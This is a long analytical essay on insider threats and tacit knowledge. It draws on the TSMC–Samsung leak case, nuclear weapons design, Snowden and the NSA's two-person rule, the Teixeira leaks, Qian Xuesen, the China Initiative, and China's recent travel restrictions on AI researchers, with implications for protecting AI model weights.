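Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing process by a length in nanometres, and a smaller number means more transistors in the same area. Liang spent nearly 20 years at TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker. He was a key figure in its work on the FinFET, a transistor with a raised fin that wastes less power at very small sizes. He left in 2009 after TSMC passed him over for head of research and development, according to AppleInsider's *Former TSMC engineer gave secret process technology to Samsung, court rules*.

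Liang's agreement with TSMC kept him from working for a competitor until February 2011. Until then he taught at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea, whose main backer is Samsung. In July 2011 he became chief technology officer of Samsung's chip-design and contract-manufacturing division. TSMC sued him late that year. It alleged that he had been leaking secrets to Samsung while he was still a professor, according to CommonWealth Magazine, which obtained a copy of the appeal verdict.

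TSMC asked the court to order Liang to keep its secrets, tell Samsung nothing about its research staff, and stop working for Samsung, according to a law firm's summary, TIPLO's *TSCM Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung* (2015). The trial judges granted the first two orders but let him keep his job because his non-compete agreement had expired. In May 2014 the appeal judges, who took account of the university's ties to Samsung, barred him from working for Samsung in any form until the end of 2015. The Supreme Court upheld their decision in August 2015. No Taiwanese court had previously barred an executive from working for a competitor after a non-compete agreement expired. But the final ruling came four years after Liang joined Samsung, when only four months of the ban remained.

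The order about research staff protected a former director's knowledge of which engineers solved the hard problems. That knowledge never appears in a process manual, and he can use it to tell a new employer whom to hire.

Liang faced only a civil suit. Taiwan added criminal penalties to its trade secrets law in 2013 and created an offence of economic espionage in 2022, according to *台積電洩密案之營業秘密保護討論* (章, 2026), a legal article on leaks at TSMC. Legislators were thinking mainly of China, but the two prominent leak cases at TSMC in 2025 involved a Japanese partner and an American competitor.

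Samsung began volume production of 14-nanometre FinFET chips in early 2015, months before TSMC's comparable 16-nanometre process. The leak may have helped Samsung catch up, according to an EE Times report summarised by MacTech (2015). 9to5Mac's *Trade secrets stolen from TSMC helped Samsung win Apple’s A9 chip business* reports that the appeal court relied on outside experts who compared the two companies' processes. PhoneArena's *Court rules that Samsung stole trade secrets from TSMC* describes evidence that the companies' chips grew more alike from the 65-nanometre generation to the 14- and 16-nanometre ones.

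The similarity between Samsung's technology and TSMC's is weak evidence of how much Liang sped Samsung up. Both companies bought machines from the same suppliers and made processors for Apple. Intel had been selling FinFET chips since 2012, so chipmakers knew that the design worked. A team at Berkeley under Chenming Hu, who had supervised Liang's doctorate, had published the basic idea in the late 1990s. To find that Liang disclosed secrets, the courts did not have to decide when Samsung would have reached 14 nanometres without him.

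SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, appointed Liang co-chief executive in October 2017, when its most advanced process was 28 nanometres. It began volume production at 14 nanometres in late 2019 and was shipping 7-nanometre chips in small numbers by 2021. TSMC had reached comparable stages in 2015 and 2018, so SMIC's lag shrank from about four years to about three.

SMIC also had state money and the kind of Dutch lithography machines that TSMC had used for its first 7-nanometre chips. It had hired engineers from Taiwan since its founding in 2000, and before Liang arrived it had paid to settle two trade-secret disputes with TSMC. Liang submitted a resignation letter in December 2020 but ended up staying. In the letter, he credited SMIC's progress to more than 2,000 engineers working under him.

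Two companies advanced quickly after hiring Liang, which suggests that he helped. But companies tend to recruit someone like him when they have already decided to spend heavily on catching up, so some of the progress would probably have come without him.

### Why drawings are not enough

Khan and Liang had tacit knowledge as well as documents. Nobody has written such knowledge down, so a newcomer has to learn it from someone who has it or work it out again. The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, studied its role in building bombs.

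The book version of the study, in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, draws on interviews with American weapons designers. By the late 1980s they had simulation programs of up to a million lines, but they still thought a prediction within 25 per cent of the measured explosive yield was "pretty good". They relied on judgement to decide which parts of a program to trust. One designer tried to put that judgement into a classified textbook and gave up. A new designer needed about five years to become useful, and the United States had perhaps fifty good designers. Factory work also depended on skill. For one warhead, the human eye was better than any instrument at telling when a metal surface was clean enough to bond.

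Many of the designers had a reason to stress this, because they opposed a ban on nuclear testing and argued that tests maintained their skills. MacKenzie replies that the few weapons scientists who supported a ban did not dispute the role of tacit knowledge.

The spread of the bomb gives a partial test of the idea. More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and after the war some of them wrote a manual from memory so that Britain could copy the American plutonium bomb. Copying it took five years, longer than developing the original. None of the British scientists knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not corrode, and they filled gaps between the explosive lenses with adhesive tape. The Soviet team had Fuchs's documents but nobody from Los Alamos, and it finished in four years.

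Those figures show no advantage to Britain from personal experience. But Stalin gave his bomb very high priority, while the British project struggled to get skilled staff released from other work. Both countries also had to produce plutonium, so we can't tell from the totals how much experienced people contributed.

The value of one person's know-how is easier to see in smaller problems. When physicists at Los Alamos made slow progress on implosion, Geoffrey Taylor, a British expert on fluid flow, supplied most of the simple physical insights they needed. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, describes a similar case with the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator. Its inventors at Berkeley published many papers, but other laboratories often could not get one to work until they hired somebody who had built one. That person could look at a faulty machine and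 suggest what to try first. A team can do this for more of the machine, because each member has worked on a different part. The British team knew little about work that none of its members had done.

A lack of tacit knowledge has delayed weapons programmes more than it has stopped them. MacKenzie notes that every country that had tested a bomb by the mid-1990s seems to have succeeded at the first attempt. North Korea's first test, in 2006, however, fell far short of the yield its government had announced. Pakistan did master implosion, though it reportedly needed several years even with a Chinese design. Dennis concludes that a programme without such knowledge will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer.

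The barrier also falls over time as manufacturers build skills into equipment. Laboratories now buy a machine to copy DNA, a job that once took a technician with "golden hands". The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) documents that American officials foresaw more than fifty years ago that determined countries could build centrifuge plants in secret. By then Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer whom the Soviet Union had captured and put to work on centrifuges, had already brought the technology west in his memory. He returned in 1956 and shared what he knew with the struggling European programmes. URENCO's bellows came from him, so Khan was asking a Dutch company for parts of an originally Soviet invention.

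### What carries over to training AI models

People at AI companies have similar experience. A paper on a new model describes the training run that worked, but the people who built the model also remember the runs that failed. They know which ideas improved a small model and did nothing for a large one. They have a sense of how to choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model, and how to mix the training data.

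Large training runs also break down. A run may occupy thousands of chips for months, and a sudden jump in the model's error could come from a faulty chip, bad data or a poor setting. A wrong guess about the cause wastes days of expensive computing. When Meta trained OPT-175B, a language model it released in 2022, hardware failures alone forced its engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times in about two months. Meta then published the team's logbook, so anyone could read some of what the engineers had learned.

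A rival can gain from hiring someone with this experience even if the person brings no files. Suppose, using invented figures, that the rival has twenty plausible ideas, each costing $5 million to test, and the new employee knows that fifteen of them fail. The rival saves $75 million and the time those tests would have taken. Researchers who move between AI companies carry such knowledge whether or not they mean to.

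Stolen model weights are useful at once because the skill of the people who trained the model is already built into them. Khan's drawings, by contrast, were of little use until Pakistan had found suppliers, bought materials and spent more than two years learning to build the machines. Running a stolen model cheaply or retraining it takes some expertise, but far more people have that than have trained a frontier model. The thief still lacks the ability to make the next model, and the stolen one loses its lead as others improve.

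A rival can probably rebuild experience faster in AI than in weapons or chips. Nuclear tests were rare and costly, and a batch of advanced chips takes months to pass through a factory, while a small training experiment can produce results in hours. Small experiments help less with problems that appear only at full scale. AI agents that can monitor a training run and fix its faults would further reduce the experience a rival needs, as the DNA-copying machine did for biologists.

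Alignment know-how may be harder to rebuild, because failures can go unnoticed. Designers at Livermore, America's second bomb laboratory, knew at once that their first test had failed because the tower holding the bomb was still standing. A model that behaves badly only in unusual situations may pass every test its developers think of. One designer warned MacKenzie and Spinardi of a similar problem with simulations, which could match the test results and still be "completely wrong for some other set of circumstances". A company that stole a well-behaved model and retrained it would need people experienced enough to doubt good test results.

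## Edward Snowden and the two-person rule

Unlike Khan and Liang, who took knowledge of their own work, Edward Snowden took files from programmes he had never worked on. He was a computer administrator at the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Newspapers began publishing the files in June 2013. The NSA responded by adopting the two-person rule, a nuclear weapons control that requires two authorised people to approve or carry out a sensitive act. AI companies now protect model weights with the same idea, which they call two-party authorization. Auditors spent years checking how the NSA applied the rule.

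### What an administrator could reach

Snowden worked at the NSA's Hawaii site for two contractors, Dell and then Booz Allen Hamilton. At Dell he was a system administrator with privileged access, meaning he could read, copy or change what ordinary users could not. Administrators need such access because someone who moves a thousand folders to a new server must be able to copy all of them, including those on subjects unrelated to the job. General Groves could separate the parts of the Manhattan Project with fences and locked cabinets, but the barriers on a computer network are mostly settings that administrators manage.

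Snowden's duties included transferring large amounts of data between servers, so the quantities he copied didn't set off an alert, according to the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures of Former National Security Agency Contractor* (2016). In March 2013 he moved to an analyst's job at Booz Allen that gave him access to more documents. He kept driving twenty minutes back to his old office after hours, although his new duties gave him no reason to go there.

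Snowden flew to Hong Kong on 19 May after telling his supervisor that he needed medical leave. Booz Allen started looking for him on 3 June and reported him to NSA security on 5 June, the day the first article appeared. He had been removing documents on and off since the previous summer.

### How much he took, and why

The committee says Snowden took 1.5 million documents. Snowden told the journalist James Bamford in 2014 that he had taken far fewer, and that he had left traces so that investigators could tell the files he copied from those he had only looked at. By August 2016 the press had published or cited fewer than 1,500 documents, less than 0.1 per cent of the committee's total. Outsiders can check only the number published or cited. The Defense Department reviewed all 1.5 million documents because it could not tell which ones a foreign government might have.

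The committee attributes the theft to a grudge. In June 2012 Snowden argued by email with a supervisor about computer updates, copied in a senior executive and received a reprimand. Two weeks later he began downloading documents in bulk. Snowden says his breaking point came in March 2013, when James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, gave Congress a misleading answer about surveillance. That testimony may have strengthened his resolve, but it cannot have started the plan, because the downloads had begun eight months earlier and he had first approached the journalist Glenn Greenwald in December 2012.

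A grudge over software updates doesn't explain much either. Snowden gave up a well-paid job and risked decades in prison, and he took the files to journalists who cared about surveillance. As with Theodore Hall, resentment or ego could have existed alongside a sincere political motive.

The committee's members adopted the review unanimously, but its evidence about Snowden's character is second-hand. To avoid disturbing a future prosecution, its staff interviewed neither Snowden nor his co-workers, and relied on officials who had read reports of interviews with them. One co-worker recalled that Snowden had defended Chelsea Manning, the soldier who leaked military and diplomatic files in 2010, but had not thought the NSA was violating Americans' privacy. The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) reports that Snowden called the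 review "rifled with obvious falsehoods", and that the full version contained evidence against the earlier summary's charges that he had overstated his injuries and lied about his education. The Intercept's founders included two of the journalists who received his documents.

The two sides also disagree about whether he tried to complain internally. Snowden says he raised concerns with more than ten officials. The committee found no evidence of this, only an email from April 2013 in which he asked NSA lawyers whether executive orders rank equally with statutes. It argues that he could have gone to Congress, and that Defense Department rules protected contractors who reported questionable activities. But it concedes that the main whistleblower statute for intelligence staff did not explicitly prohibit reprisals. The congressional committees that would have received his complaint had also known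 for years about the NSA's collection of phone records.

### Reforms, rulings and alleged damage

The first article revealed a secret court order that required the phone company Verizon to give the NSA its customers' call records every day. NBC News' *House Committee* reports that the disclosures led Congress to stop the NSA from storing the numbers Americans dialled. Under the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, phone companies keep the records and the government needs a court order to search them for a specific target.

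Courts at first disagreed about the original programme. In December 2013 one federal judge found it probably unconstitutional, and another upheld it eleven days later. An appeals court in New York ruled in May 2015 that Congress had never authorised collection on that scale. In 2020 an appeals court in California also held that the programme had broken the law, and credited Snowden with starting the public debate about it. The EU's highest court struck down an agreement on transferring personal data to the United States in October 2015, in a case that arose from the disclosures.

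The United States charged Snowden in June 2013 under the Espionage Act, under which defendants cannot argue that they acted in the public interest. He flew from Hong Kong to Moscow that month, and Russia granted him asylum in August and citizenship in 2022.

The House Intelligence Committee replies that most of the documents had nothing to do with individual privacy and concerned military and intelligence programmes. By June 2016 the Defense Department had identified 13 "high-risk issues", according to the committee's highlights from the review. Eight concern military capabilities, and the danger to American troops depends on whether Russia or China has the information. The committee expected repairs to cost billions of dollars. Its specific examples of harm remain secret, so outsiders cannot weigh them against the reforms.

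The committee also states that Snowden has been in contact with Russian intelligence since he reached Moscow. It cites a Russian legislator who said that Snowden "did share intelligence". Snowden denies any contact and says the legislator was only speculating. The evidence behind the committee's statement is redacted too.

An earlier leaker, Mordechai Vanunu, had much narrower access than Snowden, whose network rights let him collect files on the work of thousands of strangers. Vanunu was a technician at Israel's secret nuclear plant near Dimona and could photograph only the rooms he could enter. He took about 60 photographs there before he lost his job in 1985. The *Sunday Times* in London published his account in October 1986, and experts who studied it concluded that Israel had far more nuclear weapons than outsiders had assumed. By then Israeli agents had lured him to Rome, drugged him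 and shipped him to Israel. A court there later sentenced him to 18 years in prison, and he spent more than eleven of them in solitary confinement.

### A rule from nuclear weapons

In the 1950s one person could sometimes have set off an American nuclear weapon. In a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *Nuclear Explosion*, a former RAND analyst, evidently Fred Iklé, recalls that the weapons had no safety locks until 1957 and that a single airman might have had access to a weapon. He says his study recommended putting two people in charge of critical controls and fitting coded locks. Iklé's 1958 memorandum, *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*, includes the proposal for locks. The two-person rule came into force in the late 1950s and coded locks followed in 1962, according to the encyclopedia entry *Nuclear War, Prevention of Accidental*.

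The two-person rule guards against mistakes as well as malice. According to an Air Force statement in The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*, it is meant to ensure that a lone individual cannot perform "an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure" on a weapon. In a Minuteman missile silo, two officers check a launch order against a code kept in a safe with two locks, and each officer can open only one. They must then turn two keys at the same time, and the keyholes are too far apart for one person to reach both. Both officers see the order, so neither has to take the other's word for it.

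General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, introduced a version of the rule after the leaks. It was meant to prevent anyone from reaching sensitive information without a colleague's approval, according to Nextgov's *NSA Hasn’t Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018). In August 2013 he also announced that the NSA would cut its system administrators by about 90%. The Fiscal Times reported that the agency had about 1,000 of them, and The Washington Times (2013) reported that the cuts would take years and depend on a cloud system that moved and stored data automatically. If each administrator had a 0.1% chance of defecting in a year (the invented figure from the first section), going from 1,000 to 100 would lower the chance of at least one defection from 63% to about 10%.

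Missile crews rehearse launches they hope never to perform, while administrators change systems all day. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Protecting Against Leakers*, estimates that two-person control can double personnel costs, and prefers to reduce the number of people an organisation has to trust. To save money, an organisation can have one person submit a request and another approve it along with dozens of other requests. The approver then sees only a description of the act, and may not read it.

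### What the auditors found

Congress asked the Defense Department's inspector general to check whether the NSA had fixed the weaknesses that Snowden exploited. The NSA had drawn up 40 security measures and reported in June 2015 that it had completed 34. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) covers seven of the measures, chosen for their higher risk. The auditors visited four sites.

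| Measure | Result in 2016 |
|---|---|
| Set levels of administrator access according to task | Done |
| Count administrators and remove rights they did not need | Done |
| Require two people for access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly done |
| Require a second proof of identity from administrators | Partly done, with some high-risk users left out |
| Monitor everything that privileged users do | Not done effectively |
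| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not done effectively, and the number rose |
| Reduce the number of people allowed to move data on removable media | Not done effectively, and the number rose |

At three of the four sites, auditors from the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General saw unlocked server racks in rooms that the two-person rule was supposed to protect. The NSA also had no guidance on who should hold the keys.

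The auditors could not verify the NSA's cuts in privileged users. Before the leaks, the agency did not know how many it had. Officials had kept the list by hand in a spreadsheet they no longer had, and despite repeated requests they could not document the numbers before and after the cut. In the summer of 2013 they had removed some users' privileged access and made them reapply by email, but the total then rose steadily until 2016.

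The NSA's list of people allowed to move data on removable media had become corrupted in the months before the leaks. In early 2014 the agency made everyone apply again and counted the applications. It found fewer than its own unsupported estimate of the old total and declared the measure complete. Over the next year the number of approved people grew.

The public cannot tell whether Alexander's 90% cut in NSA administrators happened, because the auditors found no reliable starting figure and the declassified version of their report blacks out the totals. The auditors confirmed that the agency had removed some unnecessary rights. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017), a news report on the declassified audit, describes the NSA as having reduced its number of administrators.

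The NSA told the auditors that it had hurried because the danger was urgent, and called its progress "a good news story". The auditors agreed that it had faced an emergency but did not accept this as an excuse for having no plan and no way to measure results. Two days before they issued their report, the FBI arrested Harold Martin, another NSA contractor, who had been taking classified material home for about twenty years.

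In 2018 the NSA's inspector general found that the agency had still not properly implemented two-person access to data centres and equipment rooms. Defense One (2019) reported the same weakness six years after Alexander announced the rule.

Even a perfect two-person rule for machine rooms would have left a gap, because an administrator can access a server's files remotely. The House Intelligence Committee thought that requiring a second person's approval for transfers to removable media would have stopped Snowden or greatly reduced what he took.

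### Jack Teixeira's colleagues

Jack Teixeira, a young computer specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, leaked secrets for more than a year even though his colleagues noticed something was wrong. He maintained a top-secret network and could use his maintenance rights to read the intelligence on it. From about February 2022 he posted classified text on Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers, and in January 2023 he began posting photographs of documents. The FBI arrested him on 13 April 2023.

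The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) describes four warnings about Jack Teixeira. In the summer of 2022 a colleague saw him reading intelligence that his work did not require. On 15 September another saw him copying intelligence onto a sticky note. A superior told him to shred the note, but nobody checked what was on it or whether he had destroyed it. In October he asked such detailed questions at a briefing that leaders asked where he had got his information and ordered him to stop his research. In January 2023 a colleague saw him reading intelligence again.

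Jack Teixeira's supervisors wrote memos about three of these incidents but gave security officials only a much milder version. Three people in his chain of supervision knew they had a duty to report him and chose not to, partly because they feared security officials would "overreact". The inspector general concluded that a proper report from any of them could have shortened the leak by several months. CBS News' *Air Force watchdog finds alleged Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira's unit "failed..."* reports that the supervisors did not know he was posting the material online. The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people.

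The unit had also encouraged its computer staff to attend weekly intelligence briefings so they would understand why their work mattered. Oppenheimer had defended the Los Alamos colloquium with a similar argument. The inspector general judged that the briefings gave staff more secret information than they needed and made it harder for colleagues to question what Teixeira was reading.

Night shifts made things even easier for him. When no missions were running, a crew of three had the building to themselves, and its members sometimes worked alone for hours. Anyone on the shift could print large numbers of documents unsupervised. In *Air Force Inspector General Releases Report on Discord Leaks*, Benjamin (2023) stresses the unit's lax attitude to security. Members told inspectors that they trusted co-workers without checking what access they had.

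A federal court sentenced Teixeira to 15 years in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison*. At a later court-martial, he pleaded guilty to obstructing justice under a deal that included a dishonourable discharge, according to ABC News' *Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira pleads guilty to obstructing justice at court-martial*.

### Collusion and inattention

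A two-person rule can fail because the second person is also a defector or isn't paying attention. Suppose, for illustration, that 0.1% of approvers are defectors who would help a thief, and that a computer assigns each request to an approver at random. If every loyal approver reads every request and recognises the bad ones, collusion lets through one bad request in 1,000.

Now suppose that loyal approvers pass 10% of requests unread. The share of bad requests that get through becomes

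0.001 + 0.999 × 0.10 ≈ 10.1%

Nearly all the bad requests that get approved are approved because the approver didn't read them. Halving the proportion of defectors among approvers would lower the share of bad requests approved only from 10.09% to 10.05%, although better screening would also reduce the number of people making bad requests. If approvers left only 1% of requests unread, the share would fall to 1.1%. An organisation can measure its own share by planting fake bad requests and counting how many its approvers pass.

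Approvers may read a request without understanding it. If those who do read requests recognise only 80% of the bad ones, the share of bad requests that gets through rises to about 28%. Administrators' requests are often technical, and a person skilled enough to judge them probably has plenty of other work.

The result also depends on what happens after a refusal. If the first refusal starts an investigation, a thief gets one attempt, with a 10% chance of success. If approvers refuse requests but take no further action, a thief who tries ten times has about a 65% chance of getting at least one approved. Teixeira kept his access even though his colleagues challenged him repeatedly.

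All these figures assume that the approver's loyalty and attention don't depend on who is asking. That assumption fails when the insider can choose the approver. Suppose the 10% average comes from one approver in ten who reads nothing, while the other nine read everything. Random assignment still stops about nine bad requests in ten, but an insider who knows which colleague to ask can get every request through. Friendship has a similar effect, and so does rank, since a junior employee may not dare to refuse a manager.

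It also fails when something affects both people at once. A bitter dispute can turn both the requester and the approver against the company, as in the first section's example. A night shift or an emergency repair can make everyone careless at once. Adding a second approver should cut the 10% to about 1%, but will do much less if each assumes the other has read the request.

In the worst case, one person fills both roles in a two-person rule. The House Intelligence Committee says that Snowden obtained colleagues' security credentials by misleading them, which he denies. Someone who can log in as a colleague can approve their own requests, and the records will look as if two people were involved.

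## Driving scientists out and holding them in: Qian Xuesen and China's travel approvals

The NSA's reforms limited what people could do on its computers. Governments have also barred people they distrust from secret work or stopped them from leaving the country. The United States did both to Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who then built China's missile programme. Seventy years later, China is restricting the travel of its own AI researchers.

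### The United States loses Qian

Qian came to America from China in 1935, earned his doctorate at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory there. He worked on secret rocket projects during the Second World War. In 1945 the US military sent him to Germany to question captured engineers, including Wernher von Braun. He applied for American citizenship in 1949.

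In June 1950, four months after Klaus Fuchs's arrest, the FBI questioned Qian about communist friends and the military withdrew his clearance. He could no longer do much of his research, and within weeks he announced he would resign and go to China. Customs officers seized his luggage, which held about 1,800 pounds of books and papers, and suspected that tables of logarithms in it were code. In September immigration officers arrested him and held him for two weeks.

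Immigration officials then ordered his deportation as a foreign communist, while other officials forbade him to leave because he knew too much. For five years he had to stay in the Los Angeles area and report regularly to the authorities. Caltech kept him on, and he wrote a textbook on automatic control.

In 1955 Qian smuggled out a letter asking the Chinese government for help. Chinese diplomats raised his case at talks with the United States in Geneva, where each side wanted its citizens back. China freed eleven captured American airmen as the talks began. Washington let Qian go, and he sailed in September.

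The next year he became the first director of China's missile research academy, where few of the engineers had worked on rockets. The Soviet Union supplied missiles to copy and provided advisers until 1960. China fired its first copy that year, launched a missile with a live nuclear warhead in 1966 and put a satellite into orbit in 1970. Soviet hardware and other Western-trained scientists also contributed, so nobody can say how many years Qian saved.

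Holding Qian for five years made his military secrets out of date, but it did little to reduce his ability to train engineers and choose what they should work on. China needed that ability more than it needed American documents from the 1940s.

### Was he disloyal before 1950?

There is moderate evidence that Qian had been a communist. In the late 1930s he went to gatherings at the home of Sidney Weinbaum, a Caltech chemist. The FBI believed these were meetings of a Communist Party unit, and a police infiltrator had copied a party record that linked Qian to an alias. Qian denied joining the party and said the gatherings were social. Some of the other guests were certainly members, and a court convicted Weinbaum of perjury in 1950 for denying that he was one.

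Even if Qian joined the Communist Party, membership was legal, and Army intelligence had heard the allegations during the war and let him keep working. There is much less evidence that he spied, and prosecutors never charged him with it. In 1999 a House committee chaired by Christopher Cox presumed that he had spied for communist China. It also said he had helped design the Titan missile, a programme the Air Force began in 1955, five years after he lost his clearance. Iris Chang, who wrote his biography, found no proof of spying.

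At his deportation hearing, an official asked Qian whether he would fight for the United States against China. He answered that he owed allegiance to the people of China, and would fight on the American side if its war aims were good for them. That answer could reasonably have worried a security officer, but Qian gave it after the government had accused and jailed him, so it is poor evidence of what he felt before. His later career and his membership of the Chinese Communist Party are poor evidence for the same reason.

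His application for citizenship is better evidence, because he made it before anyone had accused him. It suggests that he meant to stay. He might still have gone home eventually, since his father lived in China and the new government wanted scientists. Dan Kimball, the Navy official who had tried hardest to keep him in the country, later called his treatment "the stupidest thing this country ever did".

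Fuchs and Qian had both associated with communists in the 1930s, which was a warning sign to investigators. Britain overlooked it and kept Fuchs, who was a spy. When the United States acted on the same sign, it lost Qian, who probably would have stayed otherwise.

### The China Initiative in court

From November 2018 to February 2022, the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage and trade secret theft for China's benefit. The department never defined what made a prosecution part of the programme, so outsiders had to assemble their own lists of cases.

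The fullest list came from MIT Technology Review, which found 77 cases and 148 defendants by December 2021. Nearly nine in ten were of Chinese heritage. Forty had pleaded guilty or been convicted, often on lesser charges. Most of the rest still faced charges, but many were abroad, out of reach of American courts, so the conviction rate is a poor measure of how many were guilty.

That month, Bloomberg News examined the 50 indictments listed on the department's web page. The largest group, 38%, accused academics of fraud or false statements, typically for failing to disclose Chinese posts or funding on a form. Prosecutors had already dropped nearly half of those cases, and none of the academics had been found to have spied. Only three of the 50 indictments alleged that secrets had reached Chinese agents.

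Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, was the first of these academics to go on trial. FBI agents watched him for 21 months and found no spying, and prosecutors then charged him with hiding from NASA that he held a post in China. The lead agent admitted in court to using false information. The jury could not agree, and in September 2021 the judge acquitted Hu, ruling that no rational jury could find that he had meant to defraud NASA. His university had fired him by then but rehired him in 2022. In January 2022 prosecutors dropped a similar case against Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

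The Justice Department had serious reasons for the programme. By its count, about 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions involved conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and about 60% of its trade secret cases had some link to China. A jury convicted Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, who had invited American aviation engineers to China to give paid talks and then pressed them for secrets. Another jury convicted You Xiaorong, a chemist who stole formulas for drink-can coatings. Andrew Lelling, a former US attorney in Boston, said there were so many disclosure cases because espionage cases take longer. Agencies that fund research also have a legitimate interest in knowing who else is paying a scientist.

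Parts of this argument are weaker than they look. The 80% figure is a share of prosecutions, which depends partly on where investigators look, and American agents had arranged Xu's arrest in Belgium seven months before the programme began. Matthew Olsen, the official who ended the programme, stood by the pending cases and said he had seen no sign of bias in the department's decisions. He still dropped the name and the approach because many people believed the department treated Chinese Americans as disloyal. Prosecutors did not need the programme to bring strong cases, such as the one in 2024 against Linwei Ding, a Google engineer charged with stealing AI files.

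### Departures and fear

*Caught in the crossfire* (2023), by the Princeton sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues, published in PNAS, is the best-known measurement of the programme's side effects. They used the affiliations on more than 200 million scientific papers to trace researchers of Chinese descent who left American institutions for foreign ones. About 900 left in 2010 and 2,621 in 2021, and departures rose faster after 2018. The share who went to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48% to 67%.

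Xie and colleagues also surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent in tenured or tenure-track jobs at US universities, between December 2021 and March 2022.

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Did not feel safe as an academic researcher in the US | 72% |
| Had thought about leaving the country | 61% |
| Were afraid to conduct research | 42% |
| Wanted to avoid applying for federal grants (among past recipients) | 45% |
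| Wanted to contribute to US leadership in science | 89% |

These numbers do not isolate the effect of the China Initiative. Departures were rising before 2018, as Chinese universities offered better pay and larger laboratories, and the later years include the pandemic and a surge in hostility to Asian Americans. The survey had no earlier round for comparison. An advocacy group, the Asian American Scholar Forum, helped to run it, and frightened people may have been more likely to answer. People who think about leaving also may not leave. Still, most past grant recipients who now avoided federal money said they did so because they feared legal trouble over a mistake on a form, which is fairly direct evidence that the prosecutions had an effect.

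A second PNAS study, by Ruixue Jia and colleagues (2024), does have a comparison group. During a parallel set of inquiries by the National Institutes of Health, the US government's main funder of medical research, scientists who had worked with colleagues in China became less productive than those who had worked with colleagues in other countries, especially when the researchers weighted publications by impact.

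Song-Chun Zhu, an AI researcher, left the University of California, Los Angeles for Beijing in 2020. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* attributes the move to a lavishly funded institute of his own and American suspicion of his background. It is hard to say how much each mattered. A Chinese recruiter can offer anyone an institute, but American suspicion makes the offer more attractive only to the people under suspicion.

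Congress considered reviving the China Initiative and dropped the idea in January 2026. Arrests and border searches of Chinese researchers have continued without it.

### China restricts its own researchers

China's controls on AI staff became public in pieces, some as published regulations and others only through reporters' unnamed sources.

| Date | Measure | How it is known |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | DeepSeek staff hand in their passports | Press reports |
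| March 2026 | Two founders of Manus may not leave China | Unnamed sources |
| May 2026 | Leading AI staff at private firms need approval to travel | Unnamed sources |
| July 2026 | Investors may not move restricted technology abroad by sending staff | Published regulation |
| 15 September 2026 | Ministries may bar people who break technology-export rules from leaving | Published regulation |
| 28 September 2026 | Some spouses and children need approval too | Unnamed sources |

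DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, startled American rivals in January 2025 with R1, a strong model that it trained cheaply. According to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, employers say they hold passports because staff may know state or commercial secrets. Some call the practice company policy, and others call it government guidance. The Wall Street Journal reported around the same time that Chinese officials were warning AI entrepreneurs against visiting the United States, partly because they feared American authorities might detain the entrepreneurs as leverage.

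Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, had Chinese founders but was based in Singapore when Meta bought it for $2 billion. Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that China's economic planning agency summoned the founders Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao to Beijing. Officials questioned them about foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave China. In April China ordered Meta to undo the purchase. By August Manus was preparing to operate independently again, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026). It is unclear whether the founders may now travel.

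Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported the restrictions in May and named Alibaba and DeepSeek. China had long controlled the travel of officials, academics and managers of state companies (Nusca, *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, 2026), but its controls had not reached so far into private firms. It is unclear whether seniority or the type of work decides who needs permission.

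The July regulation governs investment abroad. Mayer Brown's *China Issues New Outbound Investment Regulation* (2026) explains that Article 13 prohibits investors, including individuals living in China such as a start-up's founders, from exporting banned technology, or restricted technology without a licence. It also prohibits them from transferring the technology indirectly, for example by relocating technical staff, giving technical guidance across borders or arranging training overseas. The drafters evidently understood that staff carry tacit knowledge, so a company could obey an ordinary export ban on files and still move a technology by moving the team. But the article applies to investors, so it does not obviously cover an engineer who simply takes a job in California.

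The September regulation applies to citizens generally. Article 4, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), lets ministries bar someone from leaving for breaking export control rules, technology trade rules "or other regulations", if the breach may threaten the security of China's industry or technology. The article sets no maximum length for this ban, although it limits two other kinds of exit ban to three years. Article 6 requires written notice of the reasons and of any way to appeal, but officials may withhold it when telling the person could affect national security.

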